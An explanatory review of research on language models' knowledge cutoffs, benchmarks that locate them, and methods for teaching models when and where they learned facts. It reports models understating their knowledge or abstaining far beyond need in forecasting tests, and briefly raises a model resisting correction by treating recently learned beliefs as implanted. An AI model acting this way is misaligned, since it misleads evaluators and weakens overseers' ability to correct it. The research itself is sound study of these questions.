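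Denying knowledge arguably follows the instruction, because nobody knew June's inflation on 31 May. But GPT-5 only partly followed it. When told that it was the end of December 2020, the model "predicted" that Intel's shares would close January at $55.51, which was exactly right and would look like skill in a test of forecasting.

### Why a model may deny what it knows

A model with only partial knowledge can reasonably deny knowing an answer. Someone who recognizes $55.51 in a list of four prices could honestly say that they don't know Intel's closing price. GPT-5 picked the right share price 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5% of them. For interest rate decisions, which have just three familiar outcomes, all four models' claims were much closer to their accuracy. FinDendro has no option between knowing and not knowing, and its questions about figures always include a list of possible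 answers.

The prompt's wording also affects how much models claim to know. The recall prompt explicitly invites a model to admit that it doesn't know. When prompted for a prediction instead, three of the four models claimed more knowledge. GPT-4o's claims rose from 20% to 33% and Llama's from 48% to 63%. GPT-5's claims barely changed, so this difference in wording doesn't explain its denials.

*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of caution in a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. It tested the model on 1,800 multiple-choice questions about financial facts from January to September 2026. When the model had to choose one of four answers, it was right 53.8% of the time. When it could also answer "IDK" (I don't know), it did so 96.4% of the time, and 98.4% of its remaining answers were correct.

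Some of those abstentions were right, because many of the questions were about months after the model's knowledge ends. But if Astra guessed at random whenever it didn't know, its score of 53.8% means it knew about 38% of the answers, yet it answered less than 4% of the time. The prompt told it to abstain only when it had too little information to choose, and Astra evidently set a very high bar for answering. GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same company, abstained on 64% of the questions and got only 52% of the rest right.

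A model may also have learned to deny knowledge of everything after a certain date, regardless of what it can recall. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports that GPT-4o, when asked, gives October 2023 as its cutoff and denies knowing of any event from November 2023 onward. Later training may nonetheless have given it some newer facts.

Asking for probabilities would help separate these explanations. A model is being cautious if it gives 3.0% a probability of 0.9 but still answers that it doesn't know, whereas it is lucky if it gives each of the four values about 0.25 and picks the right one. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that results might differ if claims were expressed as probabilities instead of their fixed options.

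### Telling a model to forget

Researchers have also tried to move a model's cutoff back with a prompt. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told three models to act as though their knowledge ended at an earlier date, then tested them in three ways:

| Test | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Who is the US president? (cutoff 2022: Joe Biden) | 82.5% |
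| Word meanings | What does "TikTok" mean? (cutoff about 2010: the sound of a clock) | 70.0% |
| Consequences | In what year are the Tokyo Olympics? (cutoff 2018: 2020, as planned) | 19.2% |

In the tests of facts and consequences, success meant only that the model switched between two answers when it received the prompt.

The 82.5% comes from a different task than FinDendro's, where a past date left accuracy unchanged, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A model asked for the president as of 2022 has the older answer stored and only needs to select it. For June's inflation, it has no older answer to select and must make a forecast while ignoring the true figure. The Olympics question is similarly hard because the model must ignore the pandemic that delayed the games.

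Models trained to reason before answering did better on consequences. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 72% of these questions with one of the prompts, compared with 15% for DeepSeek-V3. But simply telling a model to reason can make it less accurate. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, found that "Let's think step by step" lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on consequences from 50.5% to 25.1%. They suggest that the reasoning brings up events from after the cutoff. Their own prompt, which has the model restate its cutoff in one sentence and then recall something relevant from before it, raised accuracy to 66.4%.

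These success rates depend heavily on the questions. With the same basic prompt, GPT-4o changed its answer on 14% of the questions about consequences in Gao and colleagues' test and 57% in the later test. The later test kept only questions that every model could answer without a cutoff.

Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether 900 historical events had ever happened, using prompts that set a cutoff zero to nine years before each event. They used only events that the model could date correctly, so its failures can't be due to missing knowledge. The model correctly answered "no" 72% of the time with the basic prompt and 89.5% of the time with their prompt. But the cutoff never fell after the event, so a model that said "no" whenever a prompt mentioned a cutoff would have scored 100%.

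A date in the prompt can lead a model to use what it knows about later events. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave models economic data for a past month and asked for ideas about where the market would go. It measured how much more often they expected a fall in crisis months, such as September 2008, than in calm ones. For Qwen3.6-27B, adding the date to data that didn't otherwise reveal it increased this difference by 19 percentage points.

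In another version, Jia attached false dates to the data, usually five and a half years off. Claude Haiku 4.5's gap was 49.5 points larger when Jia sorted the months by their false dates than by their real ones, so the model's pessimism followed the dates rather than the data. Telling a model to assume that it is September 2008 may therefore trigger the knowledge of the crash that the instruction is meant to exclude.

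### Other ways to find an effective cutoff

Apart from the estimate based on verb tense, the main methods look for a change in how well a model handles material from successive periods:

| Source | Material | Point taken as the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| *Dated Data* | Monthly versions of Wikipedia articles, and news articles | The month whose text the model predicts best |
| *LLMLagBench* | 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 | A sudden drop in the average score |
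| Jia | Market direction after each past month, asked up to 20 times | The last month for which the model offers an outcome more than a tenth of the time |
| Qian and colleagues | Economic figures, share prices and interest rates | The last quarter before accuracy falls halfway to chance |

*Dated Data* defines a separate effective cutoff for each source of text, such as Wikipedia. The training text for the RedPajama models included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the models predicted the versions from 2019 best. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in their training data came from before 2023, partly because filters for duplicates often miss copies that differ slightly. The method needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

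The other methods need only a model's answers, and their estimates can differ by years. Qian and colleagues put the end of Llama 3.3 70B's knowledge in mid-2021, while *LLMLagBench* found drops in February and September 2023. Jia's method gave December 2023 for Llama 3.1 70B, which matches the cutoff Meta states for both models.

The difference comes partly from the test material. The news questions cover events reported by an average of ten outlets, whereas few pages repeat the exact yen exchange rate for a particular month. Jia's measure also counts how often a model offers an outcome, right or wrong, so it reflects what the model claims to know more than what it knows, though Jia reports no cutoff for models whose answers are no better than chance. In FinDendro, too, Llama's claims extended to later dates than its knowledge did.

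FinDendro's sampling may also have made Llama's boundary too early. Interest rate outcomes make up 25% of its facts before 2021 but 6% from 2021 onward. If Llama found these easier than the other facts, its accuracy would have dropped in January 2021 without any loss of knowledge. Its measured boundary comes just two quarters later. The other models' boundaries fall in 2023 and 2024, so the new mix didn't push every model below its threshold.

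Changes in question difficulty can also distort the results of the news test. Claude Sonnet 4's score drops at news from February 2023 and again at news from December 2024, which *LLMLagBench* tentatively attributes to separate stages of training. But at least 13 of its 35 models, from nine companies, show the February 2023 drop, and it seems unlikely that so many companies ended a stage of training in the same month. The questions may get harder around that date, or the companies may have used similar web data.

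The methods agree better on Gemini 2.5, which has a stated cutoff of January 2025. The last drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the news test is in June 2024, and Jia's cutoffs for two Gemini 2.5 models are seven to eight months before the stated date, around May or June 2024. In the forum conversation from March 2025, Gemini 2.5 insisted that the date was May 2024. Its knowledge seems to become sparse at about that time, so the model may have treated the end of its knowledge as the present.

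### Results for newer models

FinCutBench has the most recent measurements. It contains 9,000 questions about Chinese and US financial facts, with 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Li and colleagues fit each model's monthly accuracy with a high level, a steady decline and a low level. The boundary is the first month at the low level. They also repeated the procedure on 1,000 random samples of the questions to see how much the date moved:

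| Model | Stated cutoff | Boundary | Middle 90% of dates from the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | None found | June 2026 | June to July 2026 |
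| Qwen 3.8 27B | None found | March 2026 | February to June 2026 |

Most of the stated dates look accurate or slightly early, but each boundary marks the end of a decline in accuracy. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025, eight months before its boundary, and GPT-5.6 Sol's in November. A rule like FinDendro's, which uses the halfway point, would give earlier dates for both. The match between Haiku 5.5's boundary and Anthropic's date therefore doesn't mean the model's knowledge is complete up to June.

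GPT-6 Astra's knowledge boundary is two months later than its stated cutoff. OpenAI has disclosed that it collected some of the model's training data as late as 6 August 2026, which could explain the difference. Anyone who relies on the stated cutoff and tests Astra's forecasting on events from May may be measuring what it remembers rather than how well it forecasts.

Li and colleagues checked the difficulty of their questions by giving them to four old Qwen 2.5 models that couldn't know the answers. Between the first and last four months of the test period, Astra's accuracy fell by 50 percentage points and the old models' by 4. Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell by only 10, so the evidence for its cutoff date is much weaker.

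The date at which a model's knowledge ends also depends on the subject. For Claude Haiku 5.5, it was March 2026 for market movements, June for industries and supply chains, and August for economic data and policy, though the August date is at the limit of what the method could detect. The test doesn't yet cover GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2.

### Tests of changing facts

Other benchmarks test whether a model knows the current answer to a question whose answer changes. An early one, FreshQA (Vu et al., 2023), groups questions by how quickly their answers change and includes some with false premises. The researchers update the answers regularly, since a fixed answer key would eventually mark correct answers wrong.

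DyKnow, by Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2024), compares models' answers with current Wikidata entries and distinguishes outdated answers from those that are wrong in other ways. EvolveBench, by Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025), separately tests whether models recall historical facts, notice when a supplied text comes from the wrong period, and decline questions with impossible dates.

*OKBench* (2025) automatically generates new questions from each day's news. Models did much worse on new facts, as expected. Giving them retrieved articles greatly narrowed the gap between small and large models, so a high score with search is weak evidence of what a model has stored.

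A correct answer doesn't always show that the model placed the fact in time. In their 2025 study of temporal robustness, Wallat and colleagues asked Mistral 7B who was prime minister of Pakistan in 1992. The model correctly named Nawaz Sharif but gave the same answer for 1970, 1995 and 2010.

One of their eight tests removed the year from questions about the past. Between 51% and 61% of the answers that had been correct with the year were still correct without it. In those cases, the model may not have used the year.

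In another test, Wallat and colleagues replaced a year such as 2019 with a phrase such as "5 years ago". They counted back from the year the model gave as the present and checked that it could do the subtraction, but the models still lost 28% to 50% of their correct answers. Moving the year from the end of the question to the beginning raised scores by 0.6% to 4.8%, which suggests that the position of Hossain and colleagues' date prefix may have helped slightly.

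### What one wrong answer can hide

Suppose a benchmark asks chatbots with web search who heads the second agency, and one of them answers C. The benchmark marks this wrong, because the head is D. Any of these faults could be responsible:

- **Missing:** the model never stored D's name, and its search found nothing useful.
- **Dispreferred:** the model stored both names but gives C by default.
- **Rejected:** the search found a page from 2026 that names D, and the model dismissed the page because of its date.
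- **Misdated:** the model stored both names but puts D's term before C's.

Examining a wrong answer closely isn't enough to find its cause. Wallat, Jatowt and Anand (2024) sorted some wrong answers by type in *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models*. When a model named the New England Patriots as Tom Brady's team in 2020, after he had moved to Tampa Bay, they classed the answer as outdated. That label is accurate, but a model could give this answer whether or not it had learned about the move.

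Follow-up questions can separate the causes. In this idealized table, the questions about June 2025 and D's term come without search, and the last two columns repeat the original question with a page that names D:

| Fault | Who headed it in June 2025? | When was D the head? | Page with no date | Page dated 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | C or a guess | A guess or no answer | D | D |
| Dispreferred | D | From March 2024 | D | D |
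| Rejected | Depends on what it stored | Depends on what it stored | D | C |
| Misdated | C | A term before 2019 | D | D |

A single score also doesn't show which remedy would help. Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 such questions right. The first never learned 35 of the 40 answers it missed, while the second learned 35 of its 40 but prefers older names. Adding a date to each question could correct most of the second model's errors but almost none of the first's.

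To tell the faults apart, a test needs:

- the start and end dates of each fact and the answer it replaced, so that graders can separate outdated answers from ones that were never right
- plain, dated and reversed versions of each question, with a correction for guessing
- facts from before and after the model's effective cutoff, measured on the same kind of fact
- a stated present date, which the researchers vary in some runs
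- runs without search, and runs in which the same page carries dates from before and after the cutoff
- separate counts of wrong answers, refusals and denials, both with and without an "I don't know" option
- a control model too old to know the answers, to show whether the later questions are harder

None of the tests described here meets all of these conditions. FinDendro nearly meets the conditions on guessing and denials but never gives the model a page to read, and benchmarks that supply outdated passages rarely check what the model had already learned. A combined test would not need to be very large. Eight prompts for each of FinDendro's 2,226 facts would come to 17,808 prompts per model, twice as many as FinDendro uses now.

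## Training and instructing models to say when they learned something

Follow-up questions can show a developer why a model answered C instead of D, but a user who doubts an answer is more likely to ask, "When did you learn that?" The model has no dated list of what it learned, so it needs its developer's help to answer accurately, either through changes to its training or through instructions in its prompt.

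### What the question can mean

Suppose a user asks the model in the agency case when it learned that A is the head. The exposure time is January 2026, when the developer trained the model. The publication dates run from 2021 to 2025, because people wrote about A throughout those years. The source could be any of thousands of pages. Each of these is a reasonable answer, but a method that supplies one may not supply the others.

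The same question about B is much easier because the model only has to copy the source and publication date from the page in the conversation.

For facts stored in the weights, researchers have tried several methods:

| Method | What it can supply | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the order of training from the model's internal numbers | Whether the model trained on one thing before another | Any date, and the source |
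| Putting a date label on each training text | A publication year | Exposure time and source |
| Training separate models on separate periods | A range of years for the text | Exposure time and source |
| Giving each training document an identifier | The source | Dates, unless the developer keeps a record of them |
| Fine-tuning on answers for a particular year | A year in which the answer was right | Exposure time, publication date and source |
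| Writing an instruction in the prompt | The cutoff and the present date | Anything about an individual fact |

### The order of training leaves a trace

In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) found that a model's internal numbers partly reveal the order in which it learned things. They took four questions and answers about each of 16,000 famous people and replaced every name with an invented one, such as "sjdhf". One question was when sjdhf was born, and the answer was "1st century BC". The invented names ensured that nothing from pre-training could reveal the order.

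They divided the names into six groups and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on one group after another, making five passes through each. They then asked about every name using wording the model had not trained on, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and saved the list of numbers the model held for the last token.

Next, they averaged the lists for each group and subtracted one average from another to get a direction. All six averages fell in the order of training along the direction from the first group to the sixth. The first and sixth groups were bound to land far apart because they defined the direction, but the other four could have fallen in any order. A direction built from only the fifth and sixth groups also put the four earlier ones in order. Directions built from neighboring early groups sometimes put nearby groups in the wrong order.

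Averages can line up even when the individual names overlap too much to tell apart, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained probes on 80% of the names from two groups and tested them on the other 20%. The probes distinguished first-stage names from sixth-stage names with more than 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They were less accurate for neighboring stages, especially early ones.

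A probe reads the model's activations from outside, so it doesn't show whether the model can use that information. To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had been trained in two stages to answer "Which training stage is this from?" with A or B. It answered correctly for 79.8% of the names left out of the fine-tuning. Guessing would again score 50%, and choosing among six stages would be harder.

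Confidence alone doesn't explain the trace. A model might be surer about names it met recently, and a probe could detect that. To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained new probes on examples chosen so that both groups matched on six statistics of the model's internal numbers, and separately on seven statistics of its output, including its uncertainty. At most token positions, these probes did about as well as probes trained on the same amount of randomly chosen data. Matching the groups on some measures of confidence over longer stretches of text lowered accuracy by several percentage points, so confidence may explain part of the effect.

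The result also held for three small Qwen 2.5 models, and for Llama 3.1 8B when training adjusted only a small set of added weights. In the Llama case, the probe was right about 85% of the time. The researchers don't know whether models use the trace in ordinary answers.

### What happens when the model sees old material again

The trace could record when the model first met a name, when it last met it, or something else. Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied the training to find out:

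| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Six groups in order | Probes separate the first and sixth with over 90% accuracy |
| The same, then one earlier group again | That group moves to the most recent end |
| One group gets 15 passes instead of 5 | That group moves further toward the recent end |
| Six groups in order, then 30 passes through all of them mixed | Accuracy falls to about 63% |
| All groups mixed from the start | Accuracy is 50% |

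The second row shows that the trace doesn't record when the model first saw a group, because training on a group again moved that group. In some runs, the groups that had originally followed the repeated one also moved, and their order reversed.

The fourth row is evidence against the idea that the trace records the last exposure. After 30 mixed passes, the model had seen every group equally recently, yet the averages were still in their original order, though closer together. With more natural invented names, such as "prickly cyan mouse", accuracy fell from about 80% to about 60%. In both versions, accuracy dropped in the first few passes and then stayed mostly flat. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the distinction persists because it does no harm, so training creates no pressure to remove it. They leave open what exactly the trace represents.

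Names the model had never trained on fell at the old end of the line. In models that had completed at least four stages, the first group's average fell at the same point on the line as the averages for unseen groups, although a different direction separated them. A model that relied on position on the line could therefore mistake something unfamiliar for something it learned long ago.

### Why the order of training isn't a calendar date

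The order of the six stages would be the same whether a developer ran them in one afternoon or over six years, so someone has to know when each stage took place to turn "third of six" into a date.

Pre-training makes this harder because it usually shuffles old and new text together. The model in the agency case may have trained on a 2025 article about A before one from 2022. The last row of the table is closest to this situation, and there the probes did no better than chance. The amount of training also affects the trace, so a fact that appears on thousands of pages could look more recent than one that appears on ten.

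Even a perfect record of exposure would help little with a question about A, because it would give January 2026 for every page, whether the page was a month or four years old.

Training order would be a better guide to dates if the developer trained on text chronologically, as Li and colleagues did with monthly web crawls in *TiC-LM*. It would still be approximate, because new crawls contain many old pages. Ordinary models may also contain some usable information about order. The directions from four separate runs were nearly parallel, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that the direction already existed in the pre-trained model. They have not tested whether it reveals the order of the pre-training text.

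### What this means for corrected facts

Suppose the developer in the agency case updates the model in November 2026 by training it on articles about B. It would be useful if the model could tell that B is the newer answer from having learned it later.

The 90% result is limited evidence that this would work, because each name in that experiment appeared in only one stage, whereas the agency would appear in both the original training and the update. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a closer test, in which every person appeared in both of two stages, with different questions in each. A probe identified which stage had contained a particular question only about 60% of the time, and further mixed training removed the signal completely.

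B's name might still carry a trace of the update if it rarely appeared in the model's earlier training data. But articles about a new head often mention the old one, which would make A look recent too. Repeating old facts during an update to keep the model from forgetting them would cause the same problem. No result so far shows that a model can use this trace to choose between two contradictory facts.

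If a model could use information about when it learned something, it might also resist being corrected. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise the possibility that a model could notice that it learned several beliefs at the same time and treat them as implanted. This would be useful against a malicious edit, but harmful if the edit were a true report about B.

### Putting dates on the training text

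A developer can avoid the need to infer dates by including them in the training text. Dhingra and colleagues did this in 2021 with their year labels. Their model learned to fill in missing names, so the same sentence could have different answers:

| Label | Sentence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| year: 2012 | Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___ | Real Madrid |
| year: 2019 | Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___ | Juventus FC |

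Researchers trained two models on news from 2010 to 2018, one with date labels and one without. They tested both on facts that can change over time, scoring the overlap between each answer and the correct one from 0 to 100. The labels raised the score from 28.1 to 29.6 for 2010–2018 and from 19.8 to 22.2 for 2019–2020. Neither model could predict changes after the training period, so the gain for 2019–2020 came from facts that had stayed the same.

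These gains are small considering that the unlabeled model wasn't given the year in the test either. It had to give one answer for all years and often chose the most famous one. For Theresa May's position in 2014, it answered prime minister, while the labeled model correctly answered home secretary. The gain grew with model size, from nothing in the smallest model to about two points in the largest.

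Labels also reduced the training needed for updates. When Dhingra and colleagues added news from 2019, the labeled model needed 10,000 further training steps, on an even mix of old and new text, to match a model they had retrained from scratch for 300,000 steps. The unlabeled model learned the new facts too, but it got worse on the old ones.

This method makes the date an input, whereas a user asking "when did you learn this?" wants it as an output. In principle, the developer could run it backwards. Suppose a labeled model gives D these invented probabilities as head of the second agency:

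| Label | Probability of D | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| year: 2022 | 0.01 | 1% |
| year: 2023 | 0.02 | 2% |
| year: 2024 | 0.45 | 38% |
| year: 2025 | 0.72 | 60% |

If each year is equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives

*P*(year | D) = *P*(D | year) / sum of *P*(D | year) over all years

The last column shows the results, rounded to whole percentages. They correctly suggest that text naming D comes from 2024 and 2025, but they don't show when the model trained on it. Dhingra and colleagues did not test this use. They did fine-tune their models on a set of questions that included some with dates as answers, and there the labels hardly helped, raising the main model's exact-match score from 4.7% to 5.1%.

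*TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct approach from 2022. A model called TempoBERT sometimes had to fill in the date label during training, which made it considerably better at dating sentences.

Large models now train with other kinds of labels. *Step 3.5 Flash*, a 2026 report on a large open model, lists labels for content type, language, subject area and source, but none for date. The developers first trained the model to predict both the labels and the text, then kept the labels as input but stopped training the model to predict them. Because each label comes before its text, this teaches the model what to expect from a source, which is different from naming the source of a fact afterwards.

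### Training a separate expert for each period

Faro and colleagues trained six small models, which they call experts, on two-year slices of web text from 2013–2014 to 2023–2024. To answer a question about a given year, their system, TiMoE, switches off the later experts and combines the predictions of the others:

*P*(word) = *w*₁ × *P*₁(word) + *w*₂ × *P*₂(word) + …

Each *P* is one expert's probability for the next word, and the weights *w* add up to 1. For a question about 2018, three experts remain. If they have equal weights and give the correct name probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the combined probability is 0.3. The 0.6 comes from the 2017–2018 expert, and averaging it with the lower probabilities from the two older experts halves it. Faro and colleagues also tried a small trained network that sets the weights according to the question.

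Faro and colleagues tested TiMoE on 10,063 multiple-choice questions whose wrong options included answers from earlier and later years. The versions with trained weights scored about 3% higher than ordinary models with 3 billion parameters, although each TiMoE expert has only 480 million. The researchers also report up to 15% fewer errors from the wrong period. The comparison slightly favors TiMoE, because it received the year as a separate setting while the other models got it only in the question.

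Splitting the text also lowered the average score on eight general tests. The best version of TiMoE scored 0.496, compared with 0.525 for a single model trained on all the text. Each expert had seen only a fraction of the text, which probably explains much of the difference.

The experts could also help date a fact. If the 2021–2022 expert gives D a probability of 0.01 and the 2023–2024 expert gives 0.4, D's name probably entered the web text during the later period. Faro and colleagues suggest comparing experts this way to trace how facts and language change. For example, the 2019–2020 expert linked "coronavirus" most closely with "lockdown".

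However, the text is dated by when it was crawled, so a page from 2012 that was crawled in 2018 belongs to the 2017–2018 expert. This can make old facts look new, but it can't put text from 2018 into an earlier expert. The cutoff is also imprecise because each expert covers two years. The system appears to include the expert that covers the question's date, so a question about 2021 could draw on text from 2022.

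### Models that have read only the past

Economists and forecasters need models with no information about what happened after a certain date. The developer of such a model can guarantee that it learned all its information before that cutoff.

Training an existing model on older text doesn't fully remove what it learned from newer text. In *Time Machine GPT*, Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024) trained 12 small models, one for each year from 2011 to 2022, on news and on Wikipedia as it stood at the end of that year. They then trained the 2022 model further on the text for earlier years. These models still assigned much higher probabilities to the names of future national leaders than models trained only on the earlier text did. Those further trained on pre-pandemic text also retained knowledge of COVID-19. A developer who tries to remove a fact by training a model on text that doesn't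 mention it should expect the model to retain some knowledge of it.

Later projects extend the idea. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) also limits the fine-tuning examples by date, so one of its models learned both its facts and its way of responding from text up to 1999. *NoLBERT* (2025) excludes older text as well as newer text, using only text from 1976 to 1995, because mixing periods can blur the meaning of words. For example, "running a program" meant organizing an event in the early 1900s. *DatedGPT* (2026) measures how well its models predict text from different years and finds that their predictions get steadily worse after each model's cutoff.

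These models are weak, though. Qian and colleagues tested 11 of them on FinDendro's financial facts. Many picked the first option whatever the question, so the researchers instead compared the probabilities the models gave to each option. The models scored 27% to 29% on facts from before their cutoffs and 25% to 28% on later ones, while guessing would score about 27%. They showed no sign of knowing the facts from either period.

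Larger models may solve part of this problem. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes models with up to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens of dated web text. They approach Google's Gemma 3 4B and Meta's original LLaMA 7B in common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension. They are still small by 2026 standards, and Qian and colleagues did not include them.

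A developer could use a set of yearly models to date a fact in the same way as a set of experts, by finding the first year whose model can state the fact. This works only if the models learned the fact, and the developer has to train and store a new model every year.

### Teaching a model to name its source

A developer can try to train a model to name the document a fact came from, rather than a date. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) attached an identifier to each of 100,000 invented documents about made-up people. Each identifier combined parts of the surnames in the document, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh" for Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston. They continued pre-training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on these documents, then fine-tuned it to answer questions and add the source document's identifier.

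The fine-tuning used only half the documents. To cite the other half, the model had to apply the skill to documents it had met only in pre-training. Whether it could do so depended on where the identifier appeared:

- At the start of each document, it worked badly for both answers and citations.
- At the end, it let the model learn the facts but not cite them, apparently because the model linked the identifier with the whole document instead of each fact.
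- After every sentence, it worked best. The model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and 47.3% of those answers came with the right document as the first choice.
- At the end again, but with the model reciting the rest of the document before giving the identifier, it worked reasonably well without the repetition.

In the best case, then, the model gave both the right answer and the right source about 42% of the time. Its other correct answers came with the wrong source. Khalifa and colleagues let the model produce only identifiers of existing documents, so it could not invent a source. But a citation to a real but unrelated document may be harder to recognize as wrong than a citation to a document that doesn't exist.

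Repeating the identifiers lengthened the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The method also needed several shuffled copies of each document. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) builds on this work by adding 1.47 billion tokens of training text that links facts across documents. This takes a lot of computation, but the developer does it only once. A retrieval method in the comparison needed about 130 times as many input tokens for every question.

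Identifiers could supply dates if the developer kept a table with the publication date and training time of every document. The model would name an article from October 2022, and the table would show that the model trained on it in January 2026. This is the only method here that could answer all three versions of the question.

In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, however, every fact appeared in exactly one document. The fact that A heads the agency appears in thousands of documents, and the model learned it from all of them together. Citing one of them would give the user something to check, but it would be wrong to present that document's date as the day the model learned the fact.

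### Aligning a model to a target year

Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, came closest to teaching a model to give a date with each fact. They built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. LLaMA 2 70B's answers matched those of 2019 best, although its training data ran to September 2022. They tried to move its answers to 2022 in three ways:

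1. They put "as of year 2022, the answer is" after the question, along with five example questions and answers.
2. They fine-tuned the model on 5,000 questions with the answers for 2022, choosing questions where the model sometimes gave the right answer already. The prompts contained no date.
3. They fine-tuned it on the latest answer it seemed to know for each question, and had it state the year of that answer.

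The scores again measure overlap with the correct answer, out of 100. The last column compares each answer with the correct ones for all years and uses the best match, so it gives credit for outdated answers:

| Method | Match with 2022 | Match with any year |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Year and examples in the prompt | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuning on answers for 2022 | 27.9 | 55.4 |
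| Fine-tuning on the latest known answer | 25.7 | 57.9 |

All three methods gave large gains, which suggests that the model had stored many newer answers that it did not give by default. Fine-tuning on answers from randomly chosen years did not have this effect, so the model wasn't just learning the format. But even the best score for 2022 was about half of what the same model scored when an answer from any year counted as correct. Aligning the model to 2019 worked better than aligning it to 2022, probably because the training text contained less about the final months it covered.

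For the third method, Zhao and colleagues started at 2022 for each training question and worked backwards. They sampled ten answers from the model and stopped at the first year whose correct answer was close enough to one of them. They then trained the model on a sentence that begins "Based on my latest knowledge for this question from year", followed by that year and the answer.

With a newer model and the second agency, the search would start at 2025. If the ten answers included D, the year would be 2025. If they included only C, it would be 2024, because C was still the head for the first two months of that year. The year therefore describes when the answer was last right, not when the model read about C or when the page was published.

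The wording could easily mislead a user, who may take "my latest knowledge from 2024" to mean that the model learned the fact then. In their main results, Zhao and colleagues score only the answers. A model could get the name right and add an invented year because it has learned to include one. A direct test would count how often the stated year falls within the term of the person named. It would also check whether that year is the latest one for which the model can produce the correct answer.

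Zhao and colleagues changed which stored facts the model used, but didn't test which year it treated as the present. The year-shifted fine-tuning by van Adrichem and colleagues changed the year OLMo 2 stated when asked for the date, which is a separate test that a model could pass while failing the first, or the reverse.

### Training documents about how the model behaves

Developers can also train a model on descriptions of how it should behave. Google DeepMind tried this with Gemini 3 Flash in *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026). The team generated blog posts, emails and research papers about a Gemini with certain good traits, trained the model on them, and then fine-tuned it on conversations in which the assistant showed those traits.

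The post doesn't cover date confusion. The previous post in the series, Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail*, covers it but examines removing or replacing examples of the problem, rather than adding documents about good behavior.

The team found that early versions of the model could list the desired traits when asked but didn't reliably show them in conversation. A model could likewise learn to say that it has a training cutoff and that the present is later, but still dismiss a recent document as fiction. A test of date training therefore has to include real tasks with recent documents, as well as questions about cutoffs.

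The second finding is that training can overcorrect. After the team gave the model many examples of asking for clarification when a request was unclear, it began asking for clarification even when someone asked, "What is 1+1?" Similarly, if every example warns about old information, the model could learn to warn that its information may be outdated even when giving the boiling point of water. Google DeepMind reduced such problems by checking for patterns across the whole set of examples and mixing in ordinary conversations. Training on documents still took the team weeks of failed attempts, some of which made the model much less capable.

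### What developers tell their models

Written instructions are much simpler. For example, Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the model the end date of its reliable knowledge and the current date.

These dates help the model judge new pages and also let it give a truthful but limited answer about when it learned something. It can say that a fact came from training data that end in June 2026, and that it can't tell when or where it read the fact.

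A published prompt shows what a company asks a model to do, but the model may not comply. Gemini, for example, took a correct date in its prompt as part of a fictional scenario.

In FinDendro, Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as of a past date. It presented 99% of its answers about facts from before its knowledge boundary as predictions, and 82% of those were correct. For facts after the boundary, which it had to predict, its accuracy was 39%. The instruction changed how the model described its answers, but the stored facts still determined them. An instruction such as "never claim to have learned something from a page in this conversation during training" might likewise stop the false statement, which would be an improvement for the user, without giving the model any better idea of where the fact came from.

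No published study seems to have tested whether such an instruction reduces invented stories about how a model learned something. Researchers could test this with little effort by asking a model how it knows facts from its training and facts from a page it has been given, then comparing its replies with and without the instruction.

### Comparing instruction with training

| | Instruction | Training |
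|---|---|---|
| Cost | A few sentences in every prompt | From a few thousand fine-tuning examples to a new pre-training run |
| Facts covered | All of them, but only with general limits such as the cutoff | Those with labels or identifiers, and sometimes others by generalization |
| Where it applies | Only where the operator includes the prompt | Wherever people use the model |
| Evidence | Tests on large commercial models, with mixed results | Gains mostly in small models or on invented facts |

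Zhao and colleagues offer the closest direct comparison of prompting and fine-tuning. Adding the year and a few examples to the prompt raised the score for 2022 by 10.2 points, and fine-tuning raised it by 10.7. For a developer who wants newer answers, the extra half point hardly justifies a training run. But fine-tuning also works when the user asks a plain question, without a date or examples, which helps programmers who use a model through an API and forget to supply the date.

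Training and instructions can also support each other. Fine-tuning with a dated system prompt taught one of van Adrichem and colleagues' small models to look for the date in its prompt. Developers could similarly train a model on examples that attribute a fact to a page when the page is in the conversation and to training when it isn't. These examples would be easy to make because the developer knows what each prompt contains.

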